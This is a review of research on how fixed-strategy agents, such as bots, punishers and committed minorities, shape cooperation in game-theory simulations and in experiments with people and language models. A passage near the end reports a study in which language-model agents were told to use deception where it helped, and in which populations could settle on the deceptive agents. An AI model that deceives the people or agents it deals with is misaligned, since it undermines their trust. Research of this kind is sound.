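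The set-ups also differ in what ordinary players can do. In the discrete set-up they can only always cooperate or always defect, while in the other two they can adopt any probability of cooperating between 0 and 1. This probably explains why the results differ even in a well-mixed population, where a mixture of agents should have the same effect as its average. When agents made up half of the population, cooperation remained dominant up to an r of about 0.1 in the continuous and mixed set-ups but broke down more easily in the discrete one. Isolating the agents' effect would require keeping the ordinary players' options the same and changing only how the agents produce their 90% cooperation rate.

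Si and colleagues also varied how often the agents cooperated. In the mixed set-up on the lattice, cooperation among ordinary players peaked when the agents defected some of the time, both at r = 0.01 and at r = 0.2. The continuous set-up had a similar peak at r = 0.01. Because this comparison is within one set-up, it is better evidence that agents that always cooperate can be worse for cooperation among ordinary players than agents that sometimes defect.

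### Agents that do nothing

In the optional prisoner's dilemma, a loner agent always opts out, so it can't change whether cooperating or defecting earns more. Sharma and colleagues found that loner agents had no effect on cooperation in a well-mixed population.

On a lattice with κ at 0.1, loner agents raised cooperation across the whole range of dilemma strengths. Without agents, defectors invade cooperators, players who opt out replace defectors, and cooperators replace players who opt out, in a repeating cycle. At r = 0.5, loner agents on 10% of the sites reduced the number of defectors but did not stop this cycle. At 40%, the defectors died out, and the cooperators then spread through the ordinary players who had opted out. Defectors also died out at 50%, but loner agents hemmed in the clusters of cooperators, and cooperation was lower than at 40%. Under weak imitation, the benefit disappeared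 and most players opted out.

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, found a similar peak with even simpler agents. In their basic model, "neutral" agents give every neighbour a payoff of zero, and nobody copies them. These agents help by separating cooperators from defectors and by leaving each ordinary player with fewer ordinary neighbours. On a network where everyone has four neighbours, with r at 0.4 and payoffs only weakly influencing copying, their formula gives long-run cooperation of 42% without agents and about 56% when neutral agents occupy 45% of the nodes. Adding agents beyond the peak keeps cooperators from forming clusters. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* likewise finds that agents that raise or lower everyone's payoff equally increase cooperation on networks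 but not in well-mixed populations.

The agents' average behaviour can't explain these gains, because their average influence on the choice between cooperating and defecting is zero. On a network, an agent also takes the place of an ordinary player, which can protect a cooperator from a defector or cut it off from other cooperators, depending on who the neighbours are. In Sharma and colleagues' lattice, agents that chose at random opted out a third of the time, yet they lowered cooperation where agents that always opted out raised it.

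## When do different kinds of agent work against one another, and when do they reinforce one another?

Different kinds of agent work against one another when they push ordinary players towards opposite choices. Variety alone doesn't have this effect. In several models, very different strategies that oppose the same behaviour survive together, although at least one of them would fail by itself. In most of these models, evolution can remove a harmful strategy because every player can change strategy, but it can't remove a harmful agent whose strategy is fixed.

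### Two groups that never change their minds

Opposition between agents is easiest to study in a model without payoffs. *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2011) models a population in which each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices an opinion they hold to a random neighbour. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people keep only that one. Otherwise, the listener adds it, so someone who holds only B can't switch to A in a single step. Committed people speak like everyone else but never change their opinion, which makes them fixed-strategy agents.

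A single committed group wins over the whole population once it makes up about 10% of it. When one group is committed to A and another to B, the outcome depends on the sizes of both. For some combinations of sizes, the population has two stable states, one with a majority for each side, and it stays near the state it started closer to. Xie and colleagues call this region of the model's phase diagram the beak. Outside it there is only one stable state, so the starting point doesn't matter. The beak ends at the point where each committed group makes up √10 − 3 of the population, or about 16.2%.

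The table shows how large A's committed group must be to tip the uncommitted agents to A when they all start with B. The values are calculated from the study's equations for a large, well-mixed population.

| Committed to B | Committed to A needed | Lead A needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8% | 9.8 points |
| 5% | 11.1% | 6.1 points |
| 10% | 12.9% | 2.9 points |
| 15% | 15.3% | 0.3 points |
| 16.2% | 16.2% | none |

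Committed supporters of B raise the number of committed supporters A needs, but by much less than their own number. When they grow from 5% to 10% of the population, A needs less than two percentage points more. A likely reason is that each of them replaces an ordinary person who would have held B anyway.

Xie and colleagues simulated a random network of 200 people with an average of six neighbours each. When the committed groups for A and B each started at 10% of the population, ordinary people who held only A still made up just 5% after 2,500 time steps. When A's group was raised to 12.5%, A gained the majority within 250 steps. If B's committed group is larger than 16.2%, there is no tipping point, and A gains gradually as its group grows.

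In this model, the effect of two equal, opposing groups depends on their size. With 10% on each side, an existing majority persists, and 83% of the uncommitted people hold only the majority opinion, whichever that is. Chance can eventually switch the majority, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the population. With 20% on each side, the majority disappears, and 38% of uncommitted people hold only A, 38% hold only B, and the rest hold both. The way people change their minds also matters. In the voter model, where people immediately copy a single opinion, one zealot on each side can be enough to prevent lasting agreement.

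### Antisocial punishment as an evolving strategy

In punishment games, the opposition comes from players who fine cooperators. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, let such players evolve alongside all the others. Each player contributes to a common pool, takes a share without contributing, or opts out for a small fixed payoff. Each player also has a rule for whether to fine each of three groups afterwards: contributors, non-contributors, and those who opted out. The three actions and eight possible rules make 24 strategies.

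Averaged over 100,000 random sets of payoffs, cooperation was 34% without punishment. It rose to 87% when the only punishment was by cooperators against defectors. When all 24 strategies were included, it fell back to 34%, and it was below half in more than 98% of the sets.

Without punishment, cooperation, defection and opting out replace one another in the same cycle as in the optional prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators who fine defectors stop the cycle at cooperation. But defectors can stop it at defection by fining players who opt out, and those players can stop it at opting out by fining cooperators. When all three groups can punish, punishment protects whichever action is already common.

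Evolution also produced a nearly equal mix of opposed punishers. On average, 40% of players punished cooperators and 41% punished defectors. Stronger fines didn't help. Among the sets of payoffs with more than 65% cooperation, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 across all sets.

Rand and Nowak also analysed a version in which nobody can opt out, which is closer to Shen and colleagues' game. When all the punishing strategies were available, selection never favoured cooperation over defection, and defectors who punished cooperators were always the most common type.

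### How free riding among defectors can rescue punishment

*Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* shows how plain defectors who free-ride on antisocial punishers can sustain cooperation on a square lattice. Players belong to overlapping groups of five, and each group's contributions are multiplied by a fixed factor and shared equally among its members. All four strategies (cooperators, defectors, cooperators who punish and defectors who punish) evolve as players copy one another.

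With a factor of 3.8, cooperators can survive in clusters without any punishment, and antisocial punishers survive only in a tiny range of fines and costs. With a factor of 3.0, clustering isn't enough, and cooperation dies out whatever the fine and the cost if the only players are prosocial and antisocial punishers. But if plain defectors and unconditional cooperators are also present, prosocial punishers can take over the entire lattice.

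In a run with 640,000 players on a lattice, a fine of 0.8 and a punishing cost of 0.36, both kinds of cooperator nearly vanished early in the takeover. The two kinds of defector filled the space. Neither had an advantage, because antisocial punishers incur no punishing cost when there are no cooperators to fine. One small cluster of prosocial punishers survived inside an area of plain defectors.

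The cluster of prosocial punishers then let nearby plain defectors earn more than antisocial punishers. In a group with one prosocial punisher, a defector of either kind loses 0.2 to that punisher's fine, but an antisocial punisher also pays 0.09 to fine the punisher back. Plain defectors next to the cluster therefore spread outwards into the antisocial punishers' territory, while the prosocial punishers spread into the plain defectors from the inside. The ring of plain defectors kept the two kinds of punisher apart as it moved outwards. Once the antisocial punishers had died out, the prosocial punishers replaced the remaining defectors.

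Szolnoki and Perc tested this explanation on a lattice they arranged by hand. They surrounded a small block of prosocial punishers with a thin layer of plain defectors, put a much larger block without such a layer in another corner, and filled the rest with antisocial punishers. The large block shrank, while the small one grew until it filled the lattice.

A higher cost of punishing can help the prosocial punishers, because it increases the plain defectors' advantage over antisocial punishers. With a cost of 0.065 and a fine of 0.52, that advantage is too small for any strategy to take over, and the three keep replacing one another in a cycle. But if the cost is too high relative to the fine, both kinds of cooperator die out.

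The mechanism needs a large lattice, since on a small one the last prosocial punishers may disappear before they reach a protected spot. Szolnoki and Perc think this explains why a 2010 study by Rand and colleagues, which found that antisocial punishment could block cooperation, got results that depended heavily on the starting mix of strategies. The mechanism doesn't work in a well-mixed population. Population structure doesn't always protect cooperation, either. Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012) studied antisocial punishment in populations divided into groups and found that punishment can promote defection.

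Fixed-strategy agents would also block the last steps of the rescue. Plain defectors can protect prosocial punishers only by replacing antisocial punishers, and they cannot replace an agent that always punishes cooperators. Agents that always defect would also remain after they were no longer needed. An equal mixture on a lattice therefore contains the plain defectors that make the rescue possible, but also antisocial punishers that no neighbour can convert.

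### Strong punishers can shelter weak ones

Punishers can differ in how often they punish defectors. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2015), in *Competition and cooperation among different punishing strategies*, gave each cooperator on a lattice one of six strategies, which punish defectors 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time. Those who punish in a given group split the payoff lost by punishing. All the strategies evolve.

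With a multiplication factor of 3.5 and a fine of 0.42, cooperators who always punish can drive out the defectors when they start on 8% of the lattice. Cooperators who punish 60% of the time lose to defectors even when they start as the majority. But when the two kinds of cooperator start together on half the lattice, the defectors die out and the cooperators who punish less often keep nearly half of the space.

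The weaker punishers survive because they lose to defectors so slowly that the stronger punishers eliminate the defectors first. Cooperators who punish 40% of the time lose too quickly and die out even with the stronger punishers present.

This help is one-way, because the stronger punishers would have won anyway. Variety does have another benefit. When all cooperators punish at the same rate, raising the fine can reduce cooperation, because the fine also sets the cost of punishing. With all six strategies present, total cooperation rose steadily with the fine, because selection could remove strategies that had become too costly to use. A fixed group has no such selection, so a designer who adds six kinds of punisher also keeps the ones that do badly.

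Punishers can also compete with one another, even when they share a target. With a factor of 4.0 and a fine of about 0.2, only the cooperators who punished 60% of the time survived alongside the defectors. The other kinds of punisher died out, even those that could have coexisted with defectors on their own. Chen and colleagues explain that the leading punishers were too weak to eliminate the defectors, which gave them time to outcompete the other punishers.

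The best combination can also depend on the population's structure. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperator-driven and defector-driven punishments*, compared punishers who act more often when cooperators are common with punishers who act more often when defectors are common. Both kinds fine defectors, and both evolve. In an infinite well-mixed population, the two together promoted cooperation better than either alone. On networks, the kind that responds to cooperators was the better choice.

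### Defectors who fine other defectors

Even a defector can support cooperation by punishing other defectors. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, studied unconditional cooperators, plain defectors and defectors who fine other defectors. Shen and colleagues left the last strategy out of their mixture. The three strategies started in equal numbers on a square lattice and evolved by copying. The multiplication factor was 3.8, just high enough for some cooperators to survive without punishment.

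With a punishment cost of 0.05 and a fine of 0.6, plain defectors at first outcompeted punishing defectors because they did not bear the cost of punishing. Later, small patches of cooperators and punishing defectors formed. The punishing defectors benefited from the cooperators' contributions, and their fines kept plain defectors away from the cooperators. These patches spread, with the two strategies in a nearly constant ratio, until no plain defectors were left.

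The alliance fails if the fine is too high, because punishing defectors also fine one another and become too rare to protect anyone. The population then returns to its state without punishment. At a punishment cost of 0.01, plain defectors come back once the fine passes about 2.2, and punishing defectors disappear above about 3.9. If the cost is above 0.095, no fine makes the alliance work at this multiplication factor. In a well-mixed population, defection spreads regardless.

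### Fair proposers and strict receivers

The closest case to a designed team of fixed-strategy agents comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with 100 ordinary proposers and 100 ordinary receivers. Proposers offer either half or a tenth of the money, and receivers either insist on half or accept a tenth. Some of the fixed-strategy agents always offer half, and others always insist on it. Ordinary players change strategy by copying others in the same role, including the agents.

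Strict receivers make low offers less profitable. Fair proposers reduce the losses from being strict, because a strict receiver loses money only when it rejects a low offer. At an imitation strength of 100, the study found that fair proposers alone achieved nothing, while 58 strict receivers alone established fairness. Mixed groups still needed a total of 58, for example 20 strict receivers and 38 fair proposers.

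In Song and colleagues' results, each fair proposer replaces one strict receiver, so the total number of agents required doesn't fall. This is a weaker effect than the synergy they describe, which would reduce the total. It would still be useful to a designer who can't place enough agents among the receivers.

The figure of 58 is also doubtful. If all the ordinary receivers accept low offers and 58 strict agents join them, a low offer earns 0.57 on average and a fair offer earns 0.5. By the study's formulas, the chance that one fair proposer's strategy then takes over is about 1 in 10²⁹⁹. The chance of taking the first step away from full fairness is far higher, about 1 in 10⁴⁴, so the population should spend nearly all its time in the unfair state. By the same calculation, fairness requires about 76 strict receivers, and the mixed group of 58 also leaves the population in the unfair state.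 Standard computer arithmetic can barely represent probabilities as small as 1 in 10²⁹⁹, which may explain the study's threshold.

The numbers are less extreme at weaker imitation strengths. In the study, adding fair proposers at a strength of 10 reduced the number of strict receivers needed. This is better evidence that the two roles reinforce each other, although it doesn't show that a mixed team is smaller overall than a team of strict receivers.

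### Does the answer depend on which strategies the model allows?

García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, argue that modellers usually choose strategies by hand and that this choice can considerably change the result. The optional public goods game above is a good example. García and Traulsen recommend including every strategy of the same computational complexity, modelling the interaction explicitly, and tying assumptions to known facts about behaviour.

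A fuller set of strategies can also have the opposite effect. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026) studied a prisoner's dilemma in which players can first signal that they intend to cooperate. The signal is free and not binding. A strategy specifies whether to signal and what to do if the other player signals or stays silent. This gives eight strategies, of which an earlier model included only four. Players whose actions take signals into account have their payoff slightly reduced for the reasoning this requires.

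On a lattice, cooperation stayed high up to a dilemma strength of about 0.3 with all eight strategies, compared with about 0.15 with four. The main reason was a strategy that the earlier model had left out. Agents using it stay silent, defect against anyone who signals, and cooperate with anyone who is silent.

This suspicious cooperator helps by taking part in a cycle that keeps defectors from taking over. At a dilemma strength of 0.02 and a reasoning cost of 0.06, it invades unconditional cooperators. Silent defectors then invade it, but they lose territory to players who signal and cooperate only with others who signal. Unconditional cooperators replace those players because they don't bear the reasoning cost.

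Players using another strategy signal and then defect, exploiting those who trust the signal. At a dilemma strength of 0.2 and a reasoning cost of 0.1, this sharply reduces cooperation. In a well-mixed population, defection dominates even with all eight strategies present. The study shows that adding strategies can raise or lower cooperation, but it doesn't test a fixed mixture because all the strategies evolve.

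In the punishment game of Shen and colleagues, a player either cooperates or defects, and may fine nobody, defectors, cooperators or everyone. This gives eight possible strategies, and the four-way mixture contains half of them.

### What predicts interference

When a player chooses between plain cooperation and plain defection in the punishment game, an agent affects the difference in payoff only through whom it fines, not through whether it cooperates. An agent that fines everyone would have the same effect as one that fines nobody, because its fines on cooperators and defectors cancel. With r = 0.2 and β = 0.3, a defecting agent that fines defectors would raise a cooperator's payoff relative to a defector's by 0.1, as much as a prosocial punisher does. Such agents help an ordinary prosocial punisher less, because the punisher pays γ to fine them. With γ = 0.1, that cost cancels the whole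 gain.

The payoff cancellation also holds with the complete set of eight strategies, so it doesn't depend on Shen and colleagues having picked a convenient set. In an equal mixture of all eight, half of the agents fine cooperators, half fine defectors and half defect. The payoff effect on the prosocial punisher's lead over the defector is −0.25, the same as in the four-way mixture. Adding only the defectors who fine defectors, to make five kinds in equal numbers, would improve it slightly to −0.2. Ordinary players who could use all eight strategies might still reach a different outcome.

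Opposed targets are a good sign that agents will work against one another, but they aren't the underlying cause. *The social benefits of "anti-social" punishment* found that conditional cooperators can help sustain cooperation by fining unconditional cooperators. Agents can also interfere with one another without fining anyone, as unconditional cooperators do when they give defectors more to exploit.

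Opposed incentives predict interference better than opposed strategies do. If one kind of agent makes cooperation more profitable and another makes it less so, they work against each other whatever strategies they use. This holds when ordinary players follow payoffs closely. When players copy almost at random, the examples the agents set matter more, and a defecting agent that fines defectors would reduce cooperation because players copy its defection.

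## Do people and language models respond to fixed-strategy agents as the models assume?

People and language models respond only partly as the simulations assume. People respond to what others do, but they don't reliably copy whoever earns more, and they often treat a partner differently once they know it is a bot. Many language models contribute about the same amount whatever the stakes, but they adjust to their partners. No published experiment appears to have compared a mixture of opposed fixed-strategy agents with each kind alone, so the evidence about mixtures still comes from simulated players.

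### Do people copy whoever earns more?

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 US adults. Each person first played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a programmed partner, then played against a real participant. The programmed partner always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move.

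Unlike players who follow payoffs, most people didn't learn to exploit a partner that always cooperates, even though defecting earns more each round and brings no retaliation. In the first experiment, with 2,053 people, the odds of cooperating were 2.34 times as high with the constant cooperator as with the random partner, and 0.56 times as high with the constant defector. Someone who cooperated half the time with the random partner would therefore cooperate about 70% of the time with the cooperator and 36% with the defector. These gaps widened over the rounds. In the copying models, this looks more like weak than strong imitation, although plain reciprocity would also explain it.

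Groups show a similar pattern. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played a ten-round public goods game in groups of three humans and one bot. Each player received 100 tokens per round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.5 and shared among the four, so each contributed token returned only 0.375 tokens to its contributor. Even so, contributions fell only from about 40–50 tokens to about 30–40. People gave more after the others had given more, though their own previous contribution was an even stronger predictor. They saw only the group's total, so they couldn't have identified the highest earner and copied that player.

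The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's previous average, and none of these strategies had a significant effect. The regression controls for what the rest of the group gave in the previous round, which could hide part of the bot's influence, but average contributions also largely overlapped across the three strategies. The effect of a single bot was probably small. If people respond to the average of the other three members, the estimate implies that switching a bot from giving nothing to giving everything raises a person's next contribution by less than 5 tokens.

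People can also do the opposite of what the agents do. *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital environments* (2026) describes a competitive rating game based on online marketplaces, in which each participant played with four people or four undisclosed bots. The bots were cooperative, neutral, deceptive or optimised for the group's performance. Bots that were more cooperative improved people's results but also led more people to rate deceptively, apparently to exploit the reliable information the bots supplied. People rated more honestly or neutrally when the bots were less cooperative. Players who follow payoffs in the snowdrift game likewise cooperate less when agents cooperate more.

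### How far does an agent's influence spread?

In the models, a player converted by an agent can convert others who never met one. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, tested this with people. They placed 24 players on a network and, in some experiments, added artificial players that contributed either everything or nothing. Across 113 experiments, they found that the benefits of cooperation spread only to direct neighbours.

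The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) describes another experiment with a similar result. Participants knew that some players were bots but not which ones. Cooperation rose slightly among the bots' direct neighbours but did not rise significantly across the network. The review also cites evidence that a few undercover cooperative bots can raise cooperation, especially when they are spread out and meet many different people.

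These local effects resemble the "sticky effect" on Shen and colleagues' lattice, where agents mainly influenced nearby players. The results give less support to models in which a few agents convert a whole population.

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports a larger test with 1,024 people in 64 networks of 16. In each of 30 rounds, players made one choice that applied to all their neighbours: pay 5 cents per neighbour to give each of them 10 cents, or keep the money. Players could also occasionally make or break a connection.

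In most conditions, each person started with one bot among about five neighbours. Some bots always cooperated, and some played tit-for-tat. Three other kinds always cooperated and also offered their human neighbour a chance to change a connection. "Random" bots chose the other person at random, "engaged" bots offered a link to a cooperator, and "disengaged" bots offered to cut a link to a defector. Eight groups played in each condition.

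| Bots added | Cooperation at start | Cooperation at end | Change in odds of cooperating per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 36.4% | −13% |
| Always cooperate | – | – | −11% |
| Tit-for-tat | – | – | −12% |
| Random | 67.2% | 68.1% | −4% |
| Engaged | 69.9% | 31.7% | −12% |
| Disengaged | 60.4% | 79.4% | +9% |

The last column converts the study's regression coefficients into percentages. Bots that only cooperated made almost no difference, and tit-for-tat bots did no better. Only the disengaged bots raised cooperation during the game. Giving people more chances to change connections seems to explain part of the disengaged bots' advantage, since the random bots kept cooperation roughly steady.

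The failure of the cooperative bots is consistent with the copying models. With a cost of 5 cents and a benefit of 10, the dilemma strength r is 1, which is a very hard dilemma. In a well-mixed population under the Fermi rule, the same share of unconditional cooperators among a player's contacts could bring everyone to cooperate only if κ was above about 5, where copying is close to random. This is only a rough guide because the network was not well mixed.

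The disengaged bots worked by changing who people's neighbours were, which the models in the earlier sections don't allow. In the experiment, people were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did. Cutting links to defectors raised the share of cooperators among people's neighbours, and cooperators eventually earned more than defectors. At that point payoff copying and reciprocity both predict more cooperation, so we can't tell from the bots' success which one people were using.

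### Does it matter whether people know who is a bot?

Shen and colleagues treat anonymity as a critical assumption, and evidence from human participants supports this. Harrell and Traeger told some participants that their programmed partner was a bot and others that it was a person. Those told it was a bot had 0.35 times the odds of cooperating. For example, a 70% cooperation rate with a supposed person would fall to about 45% with a known bot.

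The label also made people respond less to their partner's behaviour. Over time, people came to cooperate less with a constant cooperator labelled as a bot than with one labelled as human, but more with a constant defector labelled as a bot. If this also happened in a mixed group, labelling the agents as bots would reduce both the good done by the cooperative ones and the harm done by the defecting ones.

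The effects continued when people moved on to a human partner. Those who had played with a labelled bot had about half the odds of cooperating with the new person (odds ratio 0.48), after adjusting for their own earlier behaviour. Earlier play with a constant cooperator raised the odds to 1.86 times their level after a random partner, while earlier play with a constant defector made cooperation fall faster. The copying models don't include the label effect, so they miss the possibility that a cooperative agent makes people less cooperative with one another because they know it is a bot.

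In a second paper, *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) isolate the effect of knowing about the bots. They put 2,192 people into four-player chains, each with two people and two bots. Players decided how many of ten tokens to pass on after seeing how generous the recipient had been to someone else. The bots gave as much as their recipient had given. Only some participants knew that bots were present.

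People who knew their chain included bots gave 0.54 tokens less on average than those who thought everyone was human. Nearly all of this reduction came from people whose recipient was a known bot. People in the same kind of chain who gave to another human gave about as much as those who thought everyone was human. In a second experiment, with one-off decisions, people were also less willing to punish someone for failing to help a bot than for failing to help a person. A society that relies on people to punish defectors might therefore tolerate defection against bots.

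The public goods experiment by Mutzner and colleagues found no such penalty. They labelled the bot as human in some groups and as AI in others. Average contributions differed by 0.40 tokens, with a 90% interval from 3.75 tokens lower in the AI groups to 2.95 higher. They concluded that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens.

That conclusion is probably too precise. The 236 participants came from about 80 groups, roughly 13 in each of the six conditions, and members of a group influenced one another. The analysis accounts for repeated decisions by the same person but not for this influence within groups. The researchers also added the equivalence test after registering their plan. Of the participants, 44 doubted what they had been told about their group, although excluding them didn't change the main result.

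Even so, the experiments are compatible. In the two studies by Harrell and Traeger, people responded to one partner whom they knew to be a bot. In the public goods game, participants saw only the total contributed by the bot and two humans, so they had little opportunity to treat the bot differently. People can also accept help from agents they recognise. Shirado and Christakis repeated the disengaged condition with every bot and every suggestion labelled, and cooperation still rose.

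### What changes when the agents adapt?

Tit-for-tat had very different effects in two of these experiments. Harrell and Traeger found that when people played with a single partner, tit-for-tat kept cooperation high and had the largest lasting benefit of the four strategies. At the start of the next stage, the odds of cooperating were 3.11 times as high for people who had played against tit-for-tat as for those who had played against the random partner.

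In Shirado and Christakis's networks, the same tit-for-tat rule had almost no effect, and the payoffs may explain why. A person with five or six neighbours had to spend about 27 cents to cooperate with all of them, while the bot could return only 10 cents in the next round. A reciprocating bot can make cooperation worthwhile by itself when it is a person's only partner, but not in a network where people treat every neighbour the same way.

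Shirado and Christakis also tested a bot that switched between two interventions, adding one bot with five connections to each of eight groups of 16 people. When a neighbour cooperated but had defecting contacts, the bot offered to cut one of those links. When all the neighbour's contacts cooperated, it offered a link to another cooperator. It also moved its own connections away from defectors and towards cooperators.

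This bot raised cooperation compared with groups that had no bots, even though it eventually offered new links in more than half of its interventions. Offering links to cooperators had failed when the bots did it for everyone from the start, because it helped defectors attach themselves to cooperators. So an intervention that lowers cooperation as a fixed rule can be part of a successful strategy if it is used at the right moment, but an equal mixture of fixed-strategy agents can't time its interventions this way.

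### Do language models behave like fixed strategies?

In these models, a language model given a goal could be either a fixed-strategy agent or an ordinary player that responds to one. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five language models in 3,950 games. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. On average, the group does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 units when p is above it, for example 20 from each player.

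The table shows one player's average total contribution. In the first two columns, six copies of the same model play together. In the last two, the model plays with five scripted partners that always contribute 0 or always contribute 4, so it earns the most by contributing nothing.

| Model | No risk | Risk of 10% or 90% | Partners give 0 | Partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
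| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 29.9 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

The models behaved almost like fixed strategies when the risk changed. Four contributed about the same at every positive risk level, and four contributed even when there was no risk and the money could achieve nothing. In the original version of this experiment, human groups reached the target in half of their games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%.

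The language models responded to their partners, though often poorly. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of scripted partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk explained at most 5%. The models may have made some early contributions to learn what their partners would do, but Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing after the outcome was settled.

The prompt could also change the supposedly fixed behavior. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4. Most models still didn't distinguish between low and high risk. A designer who treats a language model as a fixed-strategy agent therefore relies on the prompt and the partners as well as the model.

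Longer games make the conditional behaviour clearer. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into code. With the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative strategies cooperated 99% of the time with one another but only 30% of the time with its aggressive ones. The aggressive strategies cooperated about 30% of the time with cooperative opponents and never with one another. Both kinds of strategy therefore respond to their opponents, unlike the unconditional cooperators and defectors in an equal mixture.

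In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents could adapt even more. Each agent wrote a program to play the game and could read its opponent's previous program before writing the next one. Copies of the model Kimi-K2 were told to maximise payoffs, to do so without deception, or to use deception where it helped. After the first round, a language-model judge classified only 9.9% of the strategic responses as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. These agents also violated the anonymity assumption, because each could inspect the code that would determine its opponent's moves.

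Language models may also be too similar to one another to represent a population of people. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, placed 540 agents from three model families in groups sharing a stock of materials, then asked how much they would take depending on how much others took. In each family, 92% to 100% of agents were the same cooperative type. None were free riders, whereas around 30% of people are in similar tests. But the researchers acknowledge that one agent's withdrawals couldn't affect another's outcome, so there was nothing to free-ride on. The uniform answers are therefore weak evidence of how the agents would cooperate under a real conflict of interest.

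### Which language-model strategies would spread?

Several of these studies calculate what would happen if successful strategies were copied. Huynh and colleagues applied the Fermi rule to the payoffs from games between different models. In a population of six, all at one table, the rule favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed less than the others. Everyone at a table faces the same catastrophe, so whoever contributes less gets a higher payoff. At a 90% risk, groups selected this way would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if the models were chosen at random.

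In a population of 30 that formed random tables of six, the rule instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. A low contributor still does better than the others at its table, but it now also competes with players at other tables, which may have reached the target. The change appeared with only seven or eight players, but it did not hold under weak imitation.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that larger groups did worse. They asked three models to write strategies with either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" attitude, then simulated 512 users who copied one another's choice of model and attitude. The copying was weak, since users switched only 73% of the time even at the largest possible payoff gap.

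In groups of four, the Collective attitude ended up with 18% to 56% of users, depending on the game. In groups of 64, its share was only 9% to 19%, and welfare fell to between 4% and 23% of the possible range. The two studies are compatible because Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population but kept six players in each group, while Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups. Small groups are more likely to consist mostly of cooperators by chance, and mostly cooperative groups earn more.

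Repeated play can help cooperation spread. Zúñiga Bolívar started populations of 12 with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents. Agents that earned more were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced another agent until only one attitude remained. With Claude's default strategies, the aggressive attitude took over in 12% of runs. This rose to 60% when 10% of moves were randomly flipped, probably because accidental defections set off retaliation between agents that would otherwise have cooperated.

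Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the replicator equation and found that the result depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the honest or the deceptive agents. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

In all of these studies, equations and simulations determined how often each strategy was copied, based on payoffs from games that language models or their programs had played. The results therefore don't show that language models themselves copy successful agents. Harmful strategies could also die out in all of these populations, whereas fixed-strategy agents never do.

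### Has anyone compared a mixture with its parts?

The closest comparisons come from language models. Willis and colleagues measured welfare in groups of 4 to 256 strategies at every ratio of Collective to Selfish, from all Collective to all Selfish. In the public goods game, welfare for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini dropped sharply when the Collective share fell to around 40%. In a game where half the group had to contribute to avoid a disaster, mixed groups did best. All-Collective groups contributed more than necessary, and mostly Selfish groups often missed the threshold.

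Huynh and colleagues found even larger departures from the average. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, while six copies of Qwen3-235B reached it in 2% of games. If a mixed group's success rate were the average of these rates, weighted by seats, five Gemini players and one Qwen player would succeed in about 84% of games. They succeeded in 11 of 30, or 37%. Qwen usually contributed nothing in the final round, and the Gemini players had not contributed enough extra to make up the shortfall. By contrast, one Grok player's large contributions helped five Qwen players succeed in most games.

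*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compares all-altruistic, all-selfish and evenly mixed societies of language-model agents that share a resource, punish one another and vote on norms. The effect of having more altruists depended on the model. Societies of smaller models often survived longer when the agents started out selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes harvested too little and starved.

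These studies show that a mixed group can do much better or worse than the average of its parts, but they measure the results of the same agents they mix. A group with more selfish members can do badly because those members contribute less, even if nobody else changes their behaviour. The claim about fixed-strategy agents is about how everyone else responds, so testing it requires separate participants who can adapt.

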